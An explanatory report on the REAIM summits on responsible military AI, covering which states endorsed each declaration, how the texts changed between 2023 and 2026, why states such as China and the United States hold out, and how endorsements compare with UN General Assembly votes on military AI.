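# Which states endorse military AI summit declarations, and why China and others hold out

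## What are the military AI summits, and what does a state accept by endorsing a declaration?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are international conferences on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence in weapons, intelligence work, command, training and logistics. Three have taken place so far. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, together with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Each summit closed with a declaration of a few pages, which diplomats call an outcome document. The first produced the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), the second the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), and the third the Pathways to Action. A state endorses a declaration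 by having its name added to the list of supporters.

The summits go back to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament which, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The summits that followed cover a wider subject, and their declarations are much looser than a treaty. The hosts of the first summit counted about 2,000 delegates from ministries, companies, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). In Seoul, representatives of more than 90 states met at a ministerial roundtable, alongside 47 breakout sessions and an exhibition by Korean companies, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Companies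 and universities may also support the declarations, but most attention goes to the lists of states.

### How a name gets on the list

The host government writes the declaration. It also decides whom to invite, because the summits are held outside the United Nations and its membership rules. Spain set out its role as host in an agreement with the city of A Coruña, which appears in Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2026). Under the agreement, the Spanish foreign ministry worked with two other ministries to coordinate the summit's content with partner countries, run the regional consultations and preparatory meetings, and invite the foreign authorities. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, a Geneva research body, reports that it advised each of the three host states in turn (UNIDIR, 2026).

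The fullest account of how the drafting looks to the other governments is that institute's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), which summarises five regional consultations that the hosts held in 2025 to prepare for A Coruña. Some states had joined online consultations on the draft Blueprint before the Seoul summit and welcomed the chance. A few said they first saw the text at the summit. Many wanted the host to circulate its first draft earlier, though they also saw that a host might be unable to reconcile too many comments.

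A government that dislikes a sentence in a summit declaration can lobby the host and, if that fails, decline to endorse it, but it cannot veto the text. In a treaty negotiation, by contrast, delegations settle each line and one government can hold up the rest. Roughly 30 states that had sent a representative to the Seoul summit did not back the Blueprint, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, but it still became the summit's outcome.

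The host presents the finished text at the closing session, and the text is complete before the list of endorsing states is settled. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho (2024), said he was proud to present the Blueprint, cited the support of more than 60 countries, and ended the summit "with the endorsement of the Blueprint for Action", without a vote. Reuters had reported on the document earlier that day, before outsiders could tell which of the 96 states present would support it, as Lee noted in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*.

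States can continue to endorse a declaration after its summit ends, so a total for any of the summits means little without a date. In The Hague, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* that he hoped more countries would join those already on the list. The last paragraph of the REAIM Call to Action invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, and the Blueprint ends with a similar line. The Pathways to Action has no such line, but its list has stayed open in practice. Reuters counted 35 endorsers on closing day, in a story that ran as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, two analysts in Singapore counted 40. The running list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*, which begins "As of today", has since reached 45.

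### What endorsement obliges a state to do

A state that endorses a declaration accepts no legal obligations, because all three documents are non-binding. Their wording is cautious even for non-binding documents. In the Call to Action, the endorsers mostly "recognise", "stress" and "encourage". The closest they come to a promise is "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. The Blueprint introduces all its numbered paragraphs with a single phrase, in which the endorsers "invite all stakeholders" to do what follows, and the Pathways introduces its practical recommendations with the same phrase. The Blueprint uses the word "commit" three times, but each time the endorsers are inviting stakeholders, including themselves, to commit.

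The texts also do not provide for a monitoring body, a reporting deadline or a penalty. Any legal duties they mention, such as the duty to obey the law of armed conflict, already bind states whether or not they endorse.

Some governments hesitate to endorse a declaration partly because diplomats treat political texts as a basis for later rules. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore argues in *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that a binding agreement may never come, so restraint may depend on whether processes like the summits can entrench norms. Some governments evidently agree and worry about it. In the consultations that Afina describes, a number of states wanted formal deliberation to stay within the UN, and they held that view more firmly because talks elsewhere could shape their national positions and international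 commitments.

Other participants made the opposite complaint, that a non-binding text lets each state implement as much as it likes and places no greater demands on countries with advanced military AI than on those with none. Lee reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, raised a version of this in Seoul when he asked how to deal with the fact that "not everyone is complying". Both complaints can be true. The burden of endorsing is light and falls mainly on governments that feel bound by their own word or that have allies, parliaments and campaigners ready to remind them of it.

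### What the three texts contain

Six points in the declarations could limit what a state's forces do or expose how they do it. The table gives the wording on each.

| Point | REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over force | "appropriate safeguards and human oversight"; nothing on control over force | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" |
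| Human control over nuclear weapons employment | Nothing | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to such decisions | Nothing |
| Legal reviews | Nothing | "Encourage the development of effective legal review procedures" | "Conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Testing | A warning against adoption "without sufficient research, testing and assurance" | Further discussion of "rigorous testing and evaluation" | "Promote robust testing" and build it into doctrine and procurement |
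| Sharing information on national oversight | Exchange of good practices, so that states understand each other's frameworks | "exchange of information and consultations on good practices" | "Sharing appropriate information" on "oversight arrangements", voluntarily and "where consistent with national security" |
| Future rules | National frameworks, and more discussion "at the multilateral level" | Further discussion of measures, including "international normative frameworks" | No call for new international rules; a note of work under way at the UN and in Geneva |

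The declarations have become steadily more demanding about what a defence ministry does at home, most clearly on legal reviews. A legal review checks, before a force adopts a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. The 2023 text does not mention them. In 2024 the endorsers encouraged states to develop review procedures, and in 2026 they invited states to carry out the reviews. The 2026 wording adds "consistent with applicable international legal obligations", so a state outside the protocol takes on no new duty. But the reviews are a practical burden, since few countries have the capacity to conduct them, as RSIS pointed out. AI is also harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a single object.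 A small defence ministry could therefore be reluctant to endorse this paragraph even if it does not want unrestricted military AI.

The summit texts also became more specific about testing. The 2023 text contains a warning about haste, the 2024 text lists testing as a topic for discussion, and the Pathways sets out fairly specific practices: certification "where appropriate", and linking each system to the uses for which its developers have tested and validated it. The Pathways also covers audit trails, incident reporting and a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

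The paragraph on sharing information would trouble states that regard secrecy about their military AI as an asset. It covers national policies, governance structures, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessment, and a later sub-paragraph raises the possibility of visits to facilities. But the sharing is voluntary, the information need only be "appropriate", and national security overrides both, so only a very wary government would read the paragraph as an obligation.

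By contrast, the language on human control over force became weaker. The Blueprint refers directly to human control over the use of force, though the phrase "appropriate measures that relate to" softens the reference. The Pathways drops that reference and uses the word "control" only in "loss of control" and the stock military phrase "command and control". It has instead a paragraph on decision-support systems, meaning software that advises a commander, in which the right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, the function, the training and fatigue of the people involved, and the balance of risks and benefits. The 2026 paragraph on accountability is fuller than its predecessors and says explicitly that states and individuals bear responsibility and machines do not, but holding a person responsible after an attack is a weaker demand than keeping a person in control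 of it.

The most striking deletion from the Blueprint to the Pathways is the nuclear clause. In the Blueprint, the endorsers call it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. On a natural reading, "informing" would extend this beyond the launch itself to the analysis that tells a leader whether an attack is under way. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), by Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, reported that the Pathways contains nothing on human control over nuclear use, and the word "nuclear" does not appear in its full text. The Pathways also omits the Blueprint's wording on keeping AI from spreading weapons of mass destruction.

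Because of the deletion, a state that endorses only the Pathways does not endorse the nuclear sentence. The deletion is not quite a repudiation, though, since the 2026 endorsers say they are building on the Blueprint and putting its principles into practice.

Harjani and Liu find the omission unsurprising because, they argue, nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That does not fit well with 2024, when the United States endorsed the Blueprint with the clause in it and the United Kingdom, another nuclear power, co-hosted the summit. Their explanation works better for the proposal they compared the Pathways with, which called for a legally binding agreement on the subject and came from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group that the Netherlands set up after the first summit. Some opponents of nuclear weapons also had concerns about such a clause. Afina records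 that a number of Latin American and Caribbean states told the consultations that nuclear wording of this sort could lend legitimacy to weapons their region has long campaigned against. Removing the clause would have suited both groups, and it is impossible to tell from the text alone which of them Spain had in mind.

The 2026 text is again milder on future rules. The Blueprint lists "international normative frameworks" among measures for further discussion. The reference is faint, but a government opposed to new international rules could object to it. The Pathways has no equivalent. It notes recent General Assembly resolutions and the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and it describes REAIM as a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas".

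Over the series, the texts became more concrete about reviews, testing and paperwork, but less concrete about nuclear weapons, control over force and international rules. The usual description of the series as a move from general principles to concrete commitments is therefore about half right. An argument that a state stopped endorsing because the declaration got tougher has to identify the clause responsible.

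### What a missing name can mean

A list of supporters shows only which states endorsed a declaration. A state may be missing from it for at least four different reasons.

A government may have read the text and decided against it, as some of the Latin American and Caribbean states in the consultations did. They objected to the nuclear wording and to how little weight the declarations put on preventing risks before they arise. These states wanted more restraint, but a count of non-endorsers groups them with any that wanted less.

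A state may also not have endorsed because its capital did not answer in time. Approval can involve several steps, actors and levels of clearance, and a delegation that first sees the final text at the summit has a day or two to get through them. Afina heard of governments in which no ministry was clearly responsible for military AI, and of others in which ministries quarrelled because the hosts had sent them parallel invitations. Many states also felt that they needed a national AI strategy before they could endorse anyone else's text. Reuters counted 35 endorsements on the closing day of the Spanish summit, and the list later reached 45, so ten states endorsed late rather than refusing.

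A state may not have endorsed a declaration because it did not attend the summit. Many foreign ministries are short of money and staff, and some governments prefer to spend what they have on UN meetings. Participants also mentioned trouble with visas and with the reliance on English. Ukraine did not attend the first summit in 2023, according to TechSpot, but its absence was a poor guide to its views, since it endorsed the Blueprint in 2024.

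Finally, a state may be missing from the list of endorsers because the hosts did not invite it. Russia is the main example. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that the organisers did not invite Russia in 2023 and excluded it in 2024 because of its invasion of Ukraine. According to the same account, India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but declined to endorse. The 2024 list omits all three countries and does not distinguish the state that was excluded from the two that declined.

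Afina generally concludes that not endorsing did not necessarily reflect a lack of political will to engage, and she points out that many states that did not endorse the Blueprint keep attending the regional consultations. This finding deserves some caution because South Korea and Spain, which hosted two of the summits, paid for the study, and participants speaking in front of the hosts had good reason to describe a refusal as a delay. The consultations also ended before the A Coruña summit, so they cannot explain states' choices there. However, Afina attended all five meetings, and her report includes criticism the hosts would not have welcomed, such as complaints that the initiative is Western-led and open to charges of double standards.

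The innocent explanations for a missing name are more plausible for some states than for others. A country with a small foreign ministry and no AI strategy may stay off a list for years without having decided anything. But when a major military power has a large diplomatic service and its own policy on military AI, sent a delegation, knew the draft was coming and is still not on the list months later, its absence very probably reflects a decision, though the absence alone doesn't show the reasons for it.

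### Four grades of evidence about motives

At the UN, a delegation can give its official reasons in an explanation of vote. The summit lists contain only names, so claims about why a state endorsed or held back rest on evidence that varies widely in quality and falls into four grades.

An official statement is a government's on-the-record account of its own choice, given by a minister, ministry or delegation. It is the best evidence of a government's position, because the government can be held to it later. It may still be incomplete, since officials tend to offer the reason least damaging to them, and it is evidence only about the speaker's own state. When Brekelmans said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but fearing to restrict themselves while adversaries do not, he was giving the official Dutch view. His remark is only an outsider's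 opinion on what motivated Washington or Beijing.

Anonymous delegates can speak more freely than a minister. In the Reuters report in Dawn, several attendees and delegates in A Coruña blamed tension between the United States and its European allies for some countries' reluctance to sign joint agreements. These people were at the summit, but a reader cannot tell which countries they meant, or whether they were describing their own instructions or repeating gossip about another country's. The views in Afina's report are evidence of the same grade, though she often identifies the region, which makes them more useful.

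An analyst's inference is only as strong as the reasoning behind it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada made clear that it was guessing when it wrote that China opted out in Seoul "likely for strategic reasons". RSIS gave grounds for its argument about nuclear-armed states, so a reader can test it against the American endorsement of 2024. Afina told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Her judgement counts for more than that of a commentator working from the published text because she had advised on the process.

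The last grade is inference from votes elsewhere, above all in the UN General Assembly, where states have voted on several resolutions about military AI. Harjani and Liu, for example, note in an RSIS commentary that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. These votes are on record, but it is hard to infer from them how a state views a different text in a different forum. A government that thinks such talks belong at the UN can consistently vote for a resolution there and not endorse a summit declaration. A number of states said in the 2025 consultations that they want formal deliberations kept at the UN.

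## Which states endorsed each declaration?

Fifty-seven states endorsed the Call to Action when the Hague summit closed in 2023, 61 endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul in 2024, and 35 endorsed the Pathways in A Coruña in 2026. By July 2026, the Pathways had 45 endorsements. Other totals circulate for all three summits, most of them because of rounding, different counting dates, or confusion between attending and endorsing states.

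| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States attending | 80 | 96 | 85 |
| States endorsing at the close | 57 | 61 | 35 |
| Endorsers as a share of attending states | 71% | 64% | 41% |
| Later total | No documented additions | No documented additions | 45 in July 2026 |

### How the totals fit together

Almost certainly 57 countries joined the call to action at the REAIM summit in The Hague, though reporters there mostly wrote 60. DutchNews.nl used 60, Lee later wrote "around 60" for Reuters, and WebJosh's *REAIM summit over 60 nations agree to a joint call to action* (2023) gave "over 60". The figure of 57 appears in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) published a month after the summit. Javadi and Onderco (2024) gave the same figure in *What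 does global military AI governance need?*.

The Dutch government published the official list, and its wording fits a total of 57 much better than any total above 60. In June 2023 the foreign and defence ministers wrote to the lower house of parliament that more than 50 countries had joined (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2023). They were reporting a diplomatic success, so they would hardly have written "more than 50" if they could have written "more than 60". The defence minister, Brekelmans, still said "over 50" in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026). Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, links to the Dutch list and describes the total as "nearly 60".

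According to the ministers' letter, 80 national delegations attended in 2023. The letter also mentions participants from more than 100 countries, but that number includes academics, companies and campaigners as well as officials. If 80 governments attended and 57 endorsed, 23 did not. Courthouse News, an American legal news service, put the number at twenty on the closing day and added that the reasons "weren't immediately clear". That report doesn't help establish whether 57 or 60 endorsed, because twenty could be either 80 minus 60 or a rounding of 23.

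It is less clear whether any state joined the Call to Action later. Javadi and Onderco write that endorsement of the REAIM text is "not continuous", in contrast to the US-led Political Declaration, which had collected 51 states by January 2024. This overstates the rules, since the REAIM text is open to newcomers, the ministers' letter refers parliament to a "current" list of supporters, and the ministers promised to stay in touch with countries that were not yet able to join. But it may well be that no state joined later, since the Dutch government was still using the same round number for supporters in 2026.

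The sources agree much better on Seoul. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced 61 supporters. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald story carried by the Korean web portal Daum, reported the same number, as did The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), which cited a document released on the closing day. Reuters wrote "about 60", which became exactly 60 in TRT World's headline, *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. Four months later, RSIS gave the total as "more than 60", which could include one or two late additions but hardly ten.

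The Seoul summit had 1,952 participants from 96 states, including 38 at ministerial level. Slightly fewer states attended the ministerial roundtable. Of the 96 states, 35 attended without endorsing. The more common figure of roughly 30 non-endorsers, which TRT World repeated, fits the roundtable better. On either count, between 64% and 68% of attending states endorsed.

The totals of 35, 40 and 45 for A Coruña are all correct, because the list kept growing between the closing day and early July, when Harjani gave the figure of 45. Particle News' *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit* puts attendance at 85 countries. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs doesn't date each name, so its list alone doesn't show which ten were added late. According to Particle News, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom were all there on the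 first day. It also reports that bad weather diverted flights and disrupted the closing, which may have delayed a few signatures but doesn't explain a name added in April.

When each summit closed, 61 states had endorsed the Seoul declaration and 35 had endorsed A Coruña's, a fall of 26. Using A Coruña's July 2026 total of 45 reduces the fall to 16, but that comparison is unfair because it gives Spain five extra months to collect names. Lower attendance explains only a small part of the drop. If the 85 states in A Coruña had endorsed at the Seoul rate, the list would have opened with about 54 names instead of 35. Even if all ten late endorsers had sent delegations, only 53% of the states attending would have endorsed by July, still well below Seoul's share.

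### Who stayed, who left and who joined

Spain's list names every endorser. Reports on the first two summits name only the more prominent ones, but Javadi and Onderco write that every EU member except Austria and Ireland endorsed in 2023, which fills in much of the rest for that year. In the table below, a dash means that these reports do not establish the state's position for that year, not that the state refused. Germany, for example, has a dash for 2024 but may very well have endorsed.

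| State | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady endorsers** | | | |
| France, Japan, Sweden | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed; co-host | Endorsed |
| Netherlands | Endorsed; host | Co-host | Endorsed |
| South Korea | Co-host | Endorsed; host | Endorsed |
| Germany, Spain | Endorsed | – | Endorsed |
| **States that left** | | | |
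| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia | Endorsed | – | Not on the list |
| **States that joined late** | | | |
| Austria, Ireland | Did not endorse | – | Endorsed |
| Ukraine | Did not attend | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **Endorsers since at least 2024** | | | |
| Australia, Pakistan, Switzerland | – | Endorsed | Endorsed |
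| **No known endorsement** | | | |
| Russia | No invitation | Excluded | Not on the list |
| India, Israel | – | Attended, did not endorse | Not on the list |

The group of states that endorsed all three declarations is probably larger than the table shows. Twenty EU members endorsed the first and third, and probably the second too, although some may have skipped it. All six states that have hosted or co-hosted a summit (the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, the United Kingdom and Spain) are on the 2026 list.

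At least 15 of the 57 states that endorsed in 2023 are missing from the 2026 list. The United States and China are the best known and most important of them. Five others are EU members. The minimum for non-EU states comes from the totals. In 2023, 32 endorsers were from outside the EU. The 2026 list had 23, including Ukraine, which did not go to The Hague, so at most 22 of the original 32 endorsed again. At least ten non-EU states, including the United States and China, have therefore dropped off.

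That estimate depends on Javadi and Onderco having both the total and the EU exceptions right. An error of one or two countries would shift it slightly, but most of the decline would still be outside the EU. Between 2023 and 2026, the EU lost a net three endorsers and the rest of the world lost a net nine.

Fewer permanent members of the UN Security Council have endorsed each successive declaration. All except Russia endorsed the 2023 declaration, as GCSP noted. China did not endorse in 2024, leaving France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States did not endorse in 2026, leaving France and the United Kingdom.

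Austria and Ireland moved in the opposite direction. Neither endorsed the REAIM text in 2023, but both had joined the American Political Declaration by January 2024, along with the rest of the EU. They may have first endorsed a REAIM text in Seoul or only in A Coruña.

Russia is the clearest case of a state that has never endorsed any of the declarations. India and Israel probably haven't either, since none of the accounts of the Hague summit cited above names either as an endorser. Iran complained about its exclusion from the first summit, according to Javadi and Onderco, and was not on the 2026 list. Many other governments have probably never endorsed a declaration, since even the longest of the three lists covered less than a third of the UN's 193 members.

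### Common mistakes about the lists

China endorsed the Call to Action, and the most damaging mistake is to claim that it has stayed out from the beginning. Courthouse News named it among the endorsers on the day, and the Dutch ministers specifically told parliament that both the United States and China had joined. The confusion probably comes from coverage of the Seoul summit, where the Reuters headline included "China opts out". Harjani's statement that in 2026 both China and the United States failed to endorse for the first time is also easy to misread. China had already stayed off the list in 2024, so 2026 was the first time both were missing together.

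Some summaries go wrong the other way and put Russia, which had no invitation, next to China among the endorsers of 2023.

South Korea endorsed the Pathways, contrary to some reports. The Spanish ministry lists it as "Republic of Korea", between Portugal and Romania, so a reader who looks under K or S may miss it. South Korea was also a willing participant in A Coruña, where Brekelmans said the Netherlands was co-hosting the dialogue with it.

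Support rose by four endorsers between the two summits, but his speech could also lead a quick reader to think it nearly doubled. He gave the number of endorsers for the Call to Action, over 50, but the number of participants for Seoul, more than 90.

The American Political Declaration also causes confusion, because Washington launched it on the last day of the Hague summit. Javadi and Onderco suspect that this surprised the organisers. The Political Declaration is separate from the summit's document and has its own list of supporters. A state's support for one doesn't establish its position on the other, as Austria and Ireland showed in 2023.

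A few smaller errors have also spread:

- The headline at Particle News had the United States and China "abstain" in A Coruña, but there was no vote to abstain from.
- An early version of the Reuters story from Seoul, by Lee, placed the 2023 summit in Amsterdam instead of The Hague.
- DutchNews.nl traced the first summit to a parliamentary motion of 2021, while the ministers' letter to the Tweede Kamer traces it to one of April 2019. The ministers cite the document number, so their date is the safer one.

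### The 45 endorsers of 2026

The Pathways list is short enough to sort by hand, and the groups it falls into are very uneven.

| Group | Endorsers in 2026 | Missing members |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 22 of 27 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia |
| NATO | 24 of 32 | The same five, plus Montenegro, North Macedonia, United States |
| G7 | 6 of 7 | United States |
| G20 countries | 9 of 19 | Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, United States |
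| Nuclear-armed states | 3 of 9 | China, India, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| African states | 4 of 54 | All except Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal |
| Latin American and Caribbean states | 3 of 33 | All except Chile, Ecuador, Panama |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | 0 of 6 | Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

Thirty-one of the 45 states on the list belong to the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, whose members include Turkey, Georgia and Armenia. In their 2023 letter, the Dutch ministers described the endorsers of the Call to Action as regionally diverse. The 2026 list still includes states on every inhabited continent, but those outside Europe are few and spread out.

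The gaps within Europe are harder to explain than the overall pattern. Austria and Ireland, which are militarily non-aligned, were hesitant in 2023, but by 2026 all four EU members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) had endorsed. The five EU members that had not were all NATO allies on the eastern side of the alliance. Four of them border Russia, counting the exclave of Kaliningrad, and the fifth, Slovakia, borders Ukraine. Being near the war may have made some of them reluctant to accept limits on their militaries, but location alone does not explain why they held out. Finland and Norway also border Russia, Romania and Hungary border Ukraine, and all four endorsed, as did Ukraine itself. Some of the five may just not have finished the paperwork.

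Most American allies endorsed the declaration, although the United States refused to. Of the 45 endorsers, 24 are in NATO, and another four (Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea) have defence treaties with the United States in the Pacific. The United States has therefore promised to help defend at least 28 of the 45, or more than 60%. All the other G7 members endorsed the declaration. Among the Five Eyes intelligence partners, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom endorsed it, while New Zealand and the United States did not.

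France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan are the three nuclear-armed states on the list. At least four nuclear-armed states endorsed in 2023 (the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom), and four did in 2024, including Pakistan but not China. Pakistan is unusual in this group because it has no alliance with the European endorsers, its rival India declined to endorse in Seoul, and it is the only South Asian state among the 45. Its presence is a good reason not to treat the endorsers as simply a group of Western allies, though it is only one state.

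The other endorsers in the Asia-Pacific are Australia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. Large countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam did not endorse, nor did any Central Asian or Pacific island state. No member of BRICS, the grouping that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, endorsed. None of the Gulf monarchies endorsed either, and Morocco is the only Arab state that did.

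Only seven of the 87 countries in Africa and Latin America endorsed, so a few late endorsements would change the regional totals a lot. One more in Latin America would raise that region's total by a third. The low totals are also weak evidence of opposition, because officials from several regions told Afina about small ministries, missing AI strategies and slow clearance. For the ten G20 members that did not endorse, absence is stronger evidence of opposition, since most have large diplomatic services.

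Kenya has had the largest role of any African state in the summit series. It co-hosted the Seoul summit and convened the African consultations in 2024 and 2025, and Harjani reports that it will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. He says it is an open question whether that summit should produce a declaration for states to endorse. He would prefer working groups, a permanent forum for companies and more regional training. If the summit took that approach, there might be no fourth list of endorsing states.

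## Do the same states support military AI resolutions at the United Nations?

Almost all the states that endorse the summit declarations also support the UN's resolutions on military AI, but so do more than a hundred states that don't endorse the declarations. The General Assembly adopted one such resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Pathways, which followed two months later, has 45 endorsers.

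### The resolutions from the summits' founders

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025. The first draws on the Call to Action and the Blueprint, according to HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague. HCSS counts 58 endorsers for the Call to Action and 63 for the Blueprint, up from 57 and 61 on the summits' closing days, so a few states may have joined late.

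UN members vote on each of these texts twice. The first vote is in the autumn, in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and includes every member state. The second is in the full Assembly some weeks later. The two totals usually differ a little because some delegations miss one of the votes, and writers sometimes confuse them. HCSS, for example, gives the Assembly's result for 79/239 as the committee's.

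In resolution 79/239, the Assembly encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI at every level, from national to global. It also called on them to help developing countries by voluntarily sharing knowledge. Resolution 80/58 repeated the general call and added a three-day meeting in Geneva. Like the summit declarations, neither resolution is legally binding.

The table gives each result as votes for, votes against and abstentions. It also includes resolution 80/23, a separate text about AI and nuclear weapons.

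| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024), military AI | 165-2-6 | 159-2-5 | North Korea, Russia | Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
| 80/58 (2025), military AI | 166-5-5 | 167-5-5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| 80/23 (2025), AI in nuclear command and control | 115-8-44 | 118-9-44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 states, including China, India and Pakistan |

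The names for 2024 come from the United Nations press report on the committee vote, and those for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which covers the full Assembly vote.

Votes in favour rose from 159 in 2024 to 167 in 2025, but more states took part (177, up from 166), and the share in favour fell from 96% to 94%. The opposition changed more than the majority did. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against its successor. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation said the 2025 resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime". Israel and Burundi, which had neither opposed the 2024 text in committee nor abstained on it, also voted against in 2025. Argentina began to abstain, while Ethiopia and Syria stopped abstaining.

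The sponsors returned in 2026 with a third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The First Committee adopted it on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. That is the most votes in favour the committee has given any of the three resolutions, but the total doesn't show how China, the United States, Russia, India and Israel voted. The other 22 of the UN's 193 members could include every state that opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained, or one or two of those states could have changed sides.

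### The vote on AI and nuclear weapons

Resolution 80/23 concerns nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. Mexico was among the states that proposed it, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

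Harjani and Liu noted that all nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution or abstained. Six voted against it. The UN does not name China, India or Pakistan among the opponents, so they must have abstained.

| Nuclear-armed state | Military AI, 80/58 | Nuclear command, 80/23 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom | For | Against | Endorsed |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Endorsed |
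| China, India | For | Abstained | Did not endorse |
| Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Against | Against | Did not endorse |

The "For" votes in the second column are inferred, because the UN's report lists only the states that voted against or abstained. The inference is safe for these five states, since all of them voted on other texts at the same meeting.

France and the United Kingdom both supported the Blueprint in 2024, including its sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later, both voted against resolution 80/23, which had much the same aim. The United States made the same switch, though it had a new president by then. Unlike the Blueprint's sentence, the resolution covers whole systems rather than just decisions to use the weapons, is worded as a demand rather than an invitation, and ties that demand to total nuclear disarmament.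 A nuclear-armed state could object to any of these differences, so a vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a government wants to let machines make launch decisions.

### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

The meeting that the Assembly called for in resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first UN gathering on military AI. Under the modest mandate published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states were to exchange views on a report by the Secretary-General, including proposals for new norms and possible next steps, and UNODA was to write a factual summary for the First Committee.

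The United States did not attend. It had voted against the resolution that led to the meeting and had not joined the Pathways list in February, so on this evidence, a preference for either the UN or the summits can't explain its position.

Russia had also voted against the resolution, but it sent a representative, who firmly opposed any binding measures. Russia has a seat by right at the UN, but not at the summits.

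The participants considered proposals including a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on any of these but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Many governments and campaign groups warned that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for human judgement, which could lead to unintended escalation and more civilian deaths. Many participants also insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Klare attributes most of these views to participants in general, so his account is firm evidence about only a few governments.

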